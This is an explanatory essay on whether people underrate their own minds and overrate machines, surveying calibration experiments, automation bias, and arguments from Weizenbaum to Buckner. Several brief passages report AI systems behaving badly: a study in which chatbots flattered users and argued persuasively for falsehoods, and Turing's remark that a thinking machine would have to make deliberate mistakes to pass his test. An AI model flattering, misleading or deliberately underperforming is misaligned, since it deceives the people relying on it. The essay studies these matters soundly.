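# Do people underrate their own minds and overrate their machines?

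## What the claim says and how it could be tested

According to a common claim, people underestimate their own mental abilities and overestimate what their tools can do. The claim covers any tool that does mental work, from a pocket calculator to an aircraft's warning system, though most of the recent experiments concern artificial intelligence (AI).

Someone who needs to add 27 and 56 might type the sum into a chatbot and wait for the answer, though they could have worked it out in their head before they finished typing. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave American adults this sum with a chatbot on the same page, and at least a fifth of them used the chatbot.

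How someone uses a chatbot is weak evidence of what they believe about it or about themselves. A person who asks one to add some numbers may have too little faith in their own arithmetic and too much in the machine, but other explanations fit just as well. They may know they can add and wrongly expect the chatbot to be quicker. They may dislike sums, or want to check an answer they already have. Anyone who wants to test the claim therefore has to separate it into its parts first.

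### Two halves

The claim is that people both underrate their own minds and overrate their machines. Either part could be true without the other, as the example of the person with the sum shows.

| | Overrates the machine | Does not overrate the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Underrates own mind** | Doubts their own adding and thinks the chatbot never slips. The whole claim is true of this person. | Doubts their own adding, but has a fair idea of how good the chatbot is. |
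| **Does not underrate own mind** | Knows they can add, but expects more of the chatbot than it delivers. | Judges both fairly, or errs the other way and thinks too well of themselves and too little of the chatbot. |

People fall into more than one of these cells, sometimes within a single experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students predicted their own test scores and how much AI would raise them. Students in the control group expected to get 37.8% of the questions right, but the actual mean was 51.2%. They expected AI to raise their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Both halves of the claim hold for them. The treated students, most of whom had used AI in the first session, were just as pessimistic about their own scores (37.2%), but they expected AI to add only 3.0 points, close to the actual effect.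 Some practice with AI seems to have corrected students' estimates of its benefit but not their estimates of their own scores.

These students were predicting how AI would affect their own marks, which depends on both how good the AI is and how well they use it. Still, the pattern shows that finding one half of the claim to be true does not establish the other. The reverse pattern also occurs. Yu and colleagues found that people predicted well how long tasks would take them on their own but badly underestimated how long the same tasks would take with a chatbot.

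### Why "overrate" needs a score

A person who trusts a calculator to multiply has a very high opinion of it, and they are right. To show that someone overrates a machine, a researcher has to measure how well it does the task and find that the person's opinion exceeds the result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds the same comparison into a formal model, in which workers know how large an AI system is but have to guess how effectively size turns into performance. Over-perception means a guess above the true value, and under-perception means one below it.

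In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions in sets of twelve. After each set, participants guessed their own score, from 0 to 12, and the score of either an AI system or another person. Those who never learned the true results guessed, on average, that the AI had scored 3.0 points higher than they had. This is a difference between two beliefs, and it would be accurate if the AI really did score three points higher. Testing whether people overrated the AI or underrated themselves requires comparing their guesses with the actual scores.

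Psychologists who study confidence have had to be careful about what they compare with what. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 paper, separated three errors that researchers had often lumped together:

- Overestimation is judging one's performance to be better than it was. A student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right and in fact got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. A student guesses that she came top of the class when half the class beat her.
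- Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimate, whichever way the estimate errs. Researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile, and people give ranges so narrow that they contain the right answer less than half the time.

Underestimation and underplacement are the opposites of overestimation and overplacement. Overestimation and underestimation apply to machines in the same way as to people. A person overestimates a machine if they expect it to score higher than it does.

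The distinctions matter here because the same person can make opposite errors. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet mistakenly believe they did worse than others. If one researcher asked "how many did you get right?" and another asked "did you beat the average?", they could test the same people on the same hard quiz and reach opposite conclusions about whether people underrate themselves, so any evidence about how people rate themselves has to be reported with the question they were asked.

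The claim is easier to defend as a statement that people, on average and across many tasks, underrate their own minds and overrate their machines. It does not require each person to have a fixed amount of self-doubt. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) looked for that kind of consistency in overconfidence, across different tasks and over time, and found mixed evidence.

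### A worked example, and a moving target

In an invented example, a person and a machine take the same 12-question quiz. The person gets 8 right but guesses that they got 7. The machine also gets 8 right, but the person guesses that it got 11. A later version of the machine gets all 12 right, and the person, who hasn't heard about the new version, still guesses 11.

| | Person | Machine, old version | Machine, new version |
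|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Person's guess | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Error (guess minus score) | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Perceived lead over the person | – | 4 | 4 |
| Actual lead over the person | – | 0 | 4 |

With the old machine, the person fits the claim exactly. They underrate themselves by one point and overrate the machine by three, so they believe the machine leads by four points when the two are tied. Moore and Healy measure overplacement the same way, by subtracting the actual difference from the one a person believes exists.

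The person's belief stays the same when the machine is upgraded, but their guess of 11, which was three points too high, is now one point too low. A researcher who tested people before the upgrade would correctly report that they overrate machines, and one who tested them afterwards would correctly report that they underrate machines.

The last two rows show that after the upgrade, the person is exactly right about the machine's lead because they underrate themselves and the machine by the same amount. A researcher who asked only "How much better than you is the machine?" would find this person perfectly calibrated, meaning that how well they expect a person or machine to do matches how well it does. To detect either error, the researcher needs a guess and an actual score for both the person and the machine.

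Kelly and colleagues ran their study in January 2023 and chose language models to match their human players' accuracy on each topic. A participant who estimated that "an AI system" would get 11 answers right may have been wrong about those models but roughly right about a stronger one they had in mind. The same estimate for a current model might be right, or even too low.

The AI assistant being tested can change partway through a study, and its replacement can behave quite differently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI had retired that model by the fourth, which used GPT-5 instead. On the same questions, the new model flattered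 people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the old one. The new model also never gave up its assigned position in 702 conversations, while the old one had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood.

Human scores on a general knowledge quiz change little from year to year, while the scores of AI systems have mostly risen. If people revise their opinions more slowly than the machines improve, time alone will turn overestimates of the machines into underestimates. A finding that people overrated a machine therefore applies to that machine in that year, and should be reported with its date.

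### Belief, reliance and forecast

Most of the evidence so far consists of numerical estimates that people give when asked. Researchers also measure reliance, meaning whether people use a machine or follow its advice, and collect forecasts of what machines will be able to do. People often call all three trust or faith in machines, but a bias in one need not appear in another.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. In the usage it describes, over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when the advice is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. People can over-rely in this sense without overrating the machine. Suppose someone knows that they get six answers in ten right and their machine gets nine in ten right, but can't tell which of its answers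 are wrong. Their best policy is to follow the machine every time, so they will accept all of its mistakes even though their beliefs about it and themselves are accurate.

People can underrate a machine and still follow it too readily. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computerised aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, while the students' average estimate was about 82%. Yet on the six occasions when the gauges contradicted its instructions, the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

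Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or rely on its lack of an alert, when other available information shows it to be wrong. Skitka separates errors of commission, such as obeying the bad instruction, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. Errors of omission were also common among students with the aid, who on average missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

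Professionals can show the same split between what they say and what they do. *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) described a simulator study in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut an engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that pilots treat automated alerts with proper caution.

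Jones and colleagues found a similar gap with chatbots. In one experiment, some participants never learned the right answers. An assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation then talked them out of a correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants' ratings of how deceptive their assistant had been did differ between the two, so they had noticed something, but it had no detectable effect on whether they gave way.

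Forecasts are a separate matter, because they concern machines that nobody has built yet and nobody can score until the forecast date. The person who guessed 11 for the machine that scored 8 might also have expected the score to stay at 11 for the next ten years. If a new version reached 12 within a year, that person would have overrated the machine and underrated its progress. Conversely, someone could just as coherently think poorly of today's chatbots and expect their successors to outdo people in every office job by the end of the decade.

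The forecasts that attract most attention are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Surveys define AGI differently, and the definition can change people's answers considerably. People judge how far off AGI is from their beliefs about what machines can do now, how fast machines are improving, and how much human minds do, which sets the level a machine has to reach.

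### Three views

The opposite view is that people overrate their own minds and underrate their machines. In a quiz like the invented one, their guesses for themselves would typically be too high and their guesses for the machine too low. The mixed view is that people do make errors, but the errors have no fixed direction and depend on the task, the person and the machine. Some who hold this view point to human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a machine.

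Anthropomorphism is a possible cause of overrating machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, define it as attributing human characteristics, such as intentions, emotions and understanding, to things that are not human. Someone who credits a chatbot with understanding may well expect too much of it. But they may also guess its quiz score exactly, because how people talk about a machine can also differ from what they expect of it. Yasseri and colleagues note that people are polite to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines.

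The three views differ on questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether people underestimate their own scores, and whether they do so on everyday tasks as well as test puzzles. Another is whether they overestimate how many answers machines get right. A third is whether people give way too often or too seldom when a machine contradicts them, and whether a human-like voice or manner changes any of this. The history of technology is also relevant, because enough time has passed to tell whether people expected too much or too little of earlier machines.

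People who underrate the human mind set the bar for AGI too low, and will think machines are closer to it than they are. Underrating machines has the opposite effect, so someone who does both could, like the person in the quiz, judge the distance correctly because the two errors cancel out.

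## The view that people underrate themselves and overrate machines

The best-known defenders of the claim are philosophers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, and few of them tested it by asking people to estimate quiz scores. They argue from how people talk about minds and machines, and from what people are willing to hand over to machines. Many also object on moral grounds that comparing people with machines demeans people. But evidence that people are demeaned doesn't show that anyone has misjudged them. An employer who values staff only for their typing speed demeans them, even if the employer knows each person's speed exactly.

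### A mechanical picture of people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, his 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some users credited it with empathy. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers impose on their users a mechanistic point of view that can crowd out more human ones (summarized in Carr, 2008, *Eliza's World*). He still held this view in 1985, when he told an interviewer that the computer had driven man to "an ever more mechanistic view of himself" (quoted in Today in Science History).

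Weizenbaum (1972) had worked out much of this reasoning earlier, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He argued that the microscope, by letting people see microbes, helped end the belief that disease was God's punishment and so changed how people saw themselves. He expected the computer's most important effect to be of the same kind. People usually resist discoveries that hurt their pride, so it troubled him that many now seemed eager to hear that the brain was "merely a meat machine". He compared AI research to a psychoanalyst's cough, and these people to a patient who mistakes the cough for a humiliating diagnosis and rebuilds his life around it.

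Weizenbaum thought the eagerness came partly from mistaking a description that works for a theory. An engineer could build a machine that rides a bicycle by a rule such as "if you feel a displacement to the left, move your weight to the left". The machine might stay upright even if no one had learned how people ride. Similarly, a program that handles some English does not show how people understand the language, but people are tempted to believe that the program has captured something of their essence. He quoted Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who held that a man viewed as a behaving system "is quite simple" and that most of the apparent complexity comes from his surroundings. Weizenbaum thought that anyone who accepts this can no longer see a person as an autonomous individual with their own values.

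If Weizenbaum was right, people think too little of what they are, but they would not necessarily underestimate their own test scores. He also did not think poorly of machines. He wrote that Dendral, a program for chemists, commanded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates, and that specialists might be conversing with computers in natural language by the end of the 1970s. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describe him as objecting to some uses of AI without disputing that it was possible. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. On that view, a computer should not sentence criminals even if it could do so as fairly as the best judge.

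Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, answered the moral charge in a reply to Carr's essay. He took a passage in which Weizenbaum described how society had made itself dependent on computers, and replaced "computer" with "printing". The passage still made sense, yet few people regret the printing press. Kelly concluded that a technology can change people permanently and become indispensable without leaving them worse off. He may be right, but people improved by computers could still misjudge how their minds compare with the machines.

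The philosopher Günther Anders described a related feeling well before Weizenbaum. The biographical article *Günther Anders* says that in 1942 he noted signs of a new emotion, which he called Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire. Against the Current (2026) reports that his 1956 book, recently published in English as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, describes people as embarrassed beside high-quality manufactured goods because they "were born and not manufactured". Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* extends the thought to ChatGPT and even spell-checkers, saying that people go blank in front of them and defer to whatever they take to be faster and more accurate.

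Shame can be based on an accurate comparison. Someone who is ashamed of adding more slowly than a calculator is right about the speed, and is wrong only if they conclude that they are worse at thinking in general. Anders gives a reason to suspect that people draw this conclusion, but he didn't measure whether they do. He also described a "Promethean gap" between what technologies bring about and what people can comprehend or feel. That idea could just as well support the view that people underrate machines, since people who can't understand what their machines can do may expect too little of them.

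### Lowered standards

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who admired Weizenbaum, thought the error lay in how people judge machines. In his reply to Carr, he complained that mainstream computer science sprinkled the "magic dust" of specialness on its instruments instead of on people, and that computers make it easier for people to lie to themselves. His 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget* explains how people might do this. When a machine seems intelligent in conversation, it may have become smarter, or the person may have lowered their standards until it seemed so. For example, a search engine returns a mediocre result, and the user decides that it was what they wanted all along.

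Of these arguments, Lanier's comes closest to a testable prediction. If he is right, people who have used a program for months should rate its answers higher than newcomers rate the same answers, while expert graders see no improvement. Lanier offered examples but no such test.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a similar objection to the word "superhuman". In a 2024 essay, *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor argued that calling a machine superhuman because it outperforms humans at tasks treats a human being as little more than a performer of tasks, and leaves out much of what matters in a human life. People who use the word this way can be right about the scores, since a chess program does play better than any person. In Vallor's view, they misjudge which scores matter, and this lowers the standard a machine must meet to count as AGI.

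Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a more recent version of the case in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). His team asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models could reach conclusions similar to people's, but people appealed to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications, in his analysis, followed patterns of language. He calls it "epistemia" when an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge and takes fluency as a sign of truth. He adds that people unintentionally redefine judgement when they ask a model to judge.

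The experiments he describes compared models with people but did not measure how much people thought the models knew, so they don't show how common epistemia is. The written justifications are also weak evidence for his stronger claim that a model cannot represent truth at all, because a justification from a person or a model does not necessarily describe how they reached the answer.

People may also give a machine credit that belongs to other people. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to do some human mental work, so even an abacus counts. Guest then considers how the relationship affects the person. An adult who can already add loses no skill by using a calculator, but a child who uses one too early may avoid learning to add. Guest argues that chatbots also hide the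 labour of poorly paid workers who help to make them function. A user could predict the quality of a chatbot's answers perfectly and still overrate the machine, because part of the credit belongs to workers the user has never heard of.

### The first-step fallacy and its relatives

The writers so far mostly discuss how people see themselves. Others start from AI researchers' forecasts, which have often promised too much too soon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames these forecasts on four fallacies and stresses that experts as well as the public fall for them.

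The first-step fallacy is the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell found that the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 had each been described as a step towards something much bigger. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept interrupting this supposed progress.

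**Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** People see, walk and talk so easily that they assume these abilities are simple, though they have proved harder for machines than chess (a pattern called Moravec's paradox). Mitchell quotes Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. She also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who called Go one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which people find easy, is much harder for a machine.

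**The lure of wishful mnemonics.** In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell makes the same criticism of words such as "learning" and "reading", and of the names of tests. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, newspapers report that computers read better than people, but the program may have picked up statistical shortcuts that work only on that test.

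**Intelligence is all in the brain.** If so, a computer with the brain's processing power and the right software should be intelligent. Mitchell quotes one report whose author thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough, given software that might be very hard to write. She counters with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract thought depends on the systems people use to sense, move and feel.

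The second fallacy most directly supports the claim that people underrate their own minds. Someone who doesn't notice how much work goes into recognising a face will leave that work out when they estimate what a mind does. But the same fallacy can also make people underrate machines, because someone who assumes that hard things are hard for everyone will expect too little of a machine at chess or long division. It therefore predicts errors in both directions, depending on the task, as the mixed view does.

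Mitchell's list also cannot establish whether people are more often too optimistic about machines than too pessimistic. She set out to explain why forecasts had been too optimistic, so she collected mistakes that lead to optimism. Someone else could collect mistakes that lead to pessimism, such as deciding from one silly answer that a chatbot cannot reason at all. Researchers would have to count both kinds to find out which is more common.

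People still make these arguments. According to a review in The Nation (2026), people in technology tend to see programming as the hardest thing a human can do, so they take AI's growing skill at it as a sign that AGI is close. The reviewer cites the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who compares this to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs soon because they keep getting better at flying. The comparison is not very persuasive, because everyone agrees that better flying has nothing to do with eggs, while Dignum and her opponents disagree about whether better programming has as little to do with the rest of human intelligence.

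### An attempted proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a machine could think like a person in principle. What they deny is that anyone could build such a machine in practice by training it on human behaviour. Companies that call AGI inevitable are therefore overrating their methods.

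They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who enjoys better conditions than any real one. She can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her memory is limited, so her program can be no longer than some length *K*. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the smaller set that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia needs a program *A* for which

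Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking at random. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, random picking succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can be small and can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

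According to the "Ingenia Theorem", no tractable method can meet even this low standard. A tractable method has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Intractable methods might handle very simple situations, but would need astronomical amounts of time or data for realistic ones.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is NP-hard, which on a standard assumption means that no efficient method exists. The argument then runs as follows:

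1. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the whole process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.

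Ingenia's method would then solve a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that people who see themselves in decoys get a distorted and impoverished picture of their own thinking. If this conclusion held, people would underrate their minds because they overrate their machines.

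Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the weak point in step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but step 2 gives it data from a source that may have nothing to do with humans. The method could fail on the puzzle and still learn from human behaviour. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

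Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof still goes through, yet neural networks learned to label those pictures years ago. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Real data have structure that makes learning easier, as when chess players follow the rules of chess, and some learning methods suit a given structure better than others.

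The proof does restrict the data to sources that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes cryptographic functions, whose output is extremely hard to predict, and that nobody has shown that human behaviour is that hard to predict. A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out any procedure, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have little working memory, and when they do long calculations they write down intermediate steps that a machine could learn from. He claims to have shown only that it is an open question whether machines can learn to be human-like.

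The objection seems to defeat the theorem as an argument about AGI. Even a repaired proof would be about machines rather than what people believe.

The same researchers also make a better argument, which doesn't rely on a theorem. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest point out that people could predict the tides long before they could explain them, and that nobody mistakes a tide table for an explanation. Similarly, a model that predicts what people will say may reveal little about how they think. This is close to Weizenbaum's point about the bicycle. People could mistake such predictions for an explanation of their own minds even if they estimated every score perfectly. Van Rooij and Guest think some psychologists already make this mistake when they propose replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems.

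### What the newest machines have overtaken

Several of these writers argued from examples of what machines could not do, and many of those examples are now out of date. Mitchell's 2021 list of the hardest challenges for machines included carrying on a conversation, which chatbots now do routinely. Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, expected computers to lag behind people for some time on problems that call for creativity or a new way of looking at the problem. In one of his puzzles, the solver has to find the number that comes next after 8, 5, 4, 9. This means they have to stop treating the digits as quantities and notice that their English names are in alphabetical order. By late 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond such puzzles and settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

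Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", but in mathematics and programming it has. Their theorem, however, is about how closely machines resemble people. A machine could prove results that no mathematician can and still behave unlike a mathematician, so these successes neither refute the theorem nor repair its proof.

Mitchell's arguments about the four fallacies have held up unevenly. The successes in mathematics fit her second one well, since mathematics is hard for people and she expected machines to find such things relatively easy. They count against a strong reading of her fourth, because systems without bodies or feelings have now done some of the intellectual work that people admire most. Her first argument also looks weaker. She gave GPT-3 as an example of a supposed first step towards general intelligence, and today's much more general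 systems come from the same line of language models, so the comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon fits it poorly.

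## The view that people overrate themselves and underrate machines

Defenders of the opposite view can point to studies of overconfidence, to forecasts of AI that turned out too low, and to algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person. But their central argument is that people compare machines with a flattering picture of themselves, and change the standard when a machine meets it.

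### Heads in the sand

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested a motive for overrating people and underrating machines. One objection to the idea that machines could think, which he called "heads in the sand", was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people had better hope and believe they are impossible. Turing admitted that few people put it so openly, but he thought it influenced most of those who considered the question, because "we like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested that its supporters needed consolation instead.

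Someone who hopes that machines can't think may still be right that they can't. Turing had a better argument against people who say that a machine will never do some particular thing, such as learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, nearly all of them built for one narrow purpose, much as English children decide that everybody speaks English. This explanation doesn't depend on pride, and it predicts that people will underrate a new kind of machine as long as most of the machines they know are of an older kind.

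Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused Hubert Dreyfus of a similar mistake. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he complained that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something, he took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

Turing also conceded that his test might be unfair to machines. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that a man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Nobody would conclude that the man couldn't think. Yet a machine that thinks in its own way can fail because its arithmetic is too fast and accurate, and it would have to make mistakes on purpose to pass.

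### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" answered, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). This habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it became known as the AI effect.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler made this view into a "theorem" in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but he writes in his online *CV* that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about what counts as AI research, and it could be true without anyone being biased. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) cites a textbook that defined AI as the study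 of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Under that definition, a task leaves the field as soon as machines master it. Tesler's version is about how people think of intelligence, which he attributed to their wish to define humanity by an intelligence that only humans have.

Arithmetic is the oldest example. Skill at mental calculation once made a person seem clever, but pocket calculators made it much less impressive. Recognising printed letters was once a central problem in AI, but few people who scan a document today would call the scanner intelligent. In the most famous case, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and critics objected that it had won by brute force, without understanding the game.

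These examples don't show how common the effect is, because nobody has counted the abilities that people went on calling intelligent after machines acquired them. They also don't show that any one person changed their mind. If some people had always regarded chess as a test of intelligence and others never had, the second group could dismiss Deep Blue without changing their standard. There were such people 13 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Bolter (1984) reported in *Daedalus* that computers could already beat any amateur at chess, and that AI programmers found chess and logic puzzles "too mechanical and specialized" and had lost interest in chess as a goal.

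### An inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human performance. It involves defining an ability by the way humans exercise it and then overestimating how well humans do.

Buckner first applied the word to research on animals, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). Psychologists were debating whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Sceptics said that to have one, a chimpanzee would have to reason abstractly about mental states across very different situations. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, had conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with each other.

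In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) found the same fault in criticisms of neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI. Critics said that networks need huge numbers of examples, while a person can learn to recognise and draw an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. Buckner replied that this person has already spent years reading and writing other characters.

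Buckner also questioned how people count examples. He argues that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy should count as far more than one. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner thinks tens of thousands would be a fair count. That figure is rough, and many of the images must be nearly identical. It also isn't clear that counting this way closes the widest gaps. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played more than 100 million games against itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life, so he would have had to replay each one in his head about 2,000 times to catch up.

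Buckner has a stronger case with "rubbish images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Critics took the labels as proof that the networks had never really learned what the objects look like. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list, without the option of "none of these" that a person would pick. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone gave people a list of labels and asked them to guess which one the machine had chosen. Their guesses were highly accurate, so the networks seem to have picked up resemblances that people can also see.

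People also overrate how well they can explain themselves. Critics object that nobody can tell why a network reached its answer, and they often assume that a person could explain theirs. Buckner cites experiments in which people choose one of two or more options and, after a distraction, receive one they didn't choose. When asked to justify their choice, most people readily give reasons for the substituted option, often without noticing the switch. This is direct evidence that people can overrate their own minds, though it concerns how well they know their reasons rather than how well they score.

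### Unfair tests of language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extended the argument to chatbots and the models behind them. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, can fail an exam on a subject she knows well. Psychologists allow for this when they test people, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers rarely do so for language models, and are quicker to suspect that a good score hides a lack of ability than that a bad score hides an ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the failure to consider that a bad score may hide an ability "auxiliary oversight".

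Their clearest example is a grammar test. In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are rusty", the reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", and the task gets harder with each additional nested clause. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on difficult versions of these sentences. But the people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) gave the models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

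Someone who expected the models to lose the original contest was right about the score, but would be mistaken to conclude that the models couldn't handle the grammar. Auxiliary oversight therefore leads people to underrate what a machine could do with a better set-up, though it need not affect their predictions of how the machine will do on the test as given.

Defenders of the models can err in the other direction by blaming any failure on the set-up. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could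 run code. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this answer. But people also have to keep track of positions, and they manage. The excuse holds only if counting is separate from the ability being tested, and researchers can check this by giving a model a way to count and seeing whether it then does better on the analogies.

### What people do when they read about AI

Buckner, Millière and Rathkopf write mainly about researchers. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, studied how people in general react to progress in AI. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their study. They listed 20 human traits, ten that they thought AI shared (such as using logic, doing computations and remembering things) and ten that they thought were distinctively human (such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love). Of about 800 participants, half read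 an article about "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about trees. All of them rated how essential each trait was to being human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. The result held in further experiments, including one in which the researchers told people only that AI was improving. Santoro and Monin report that nearly 5,000 people took part in the four experiments, all run in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

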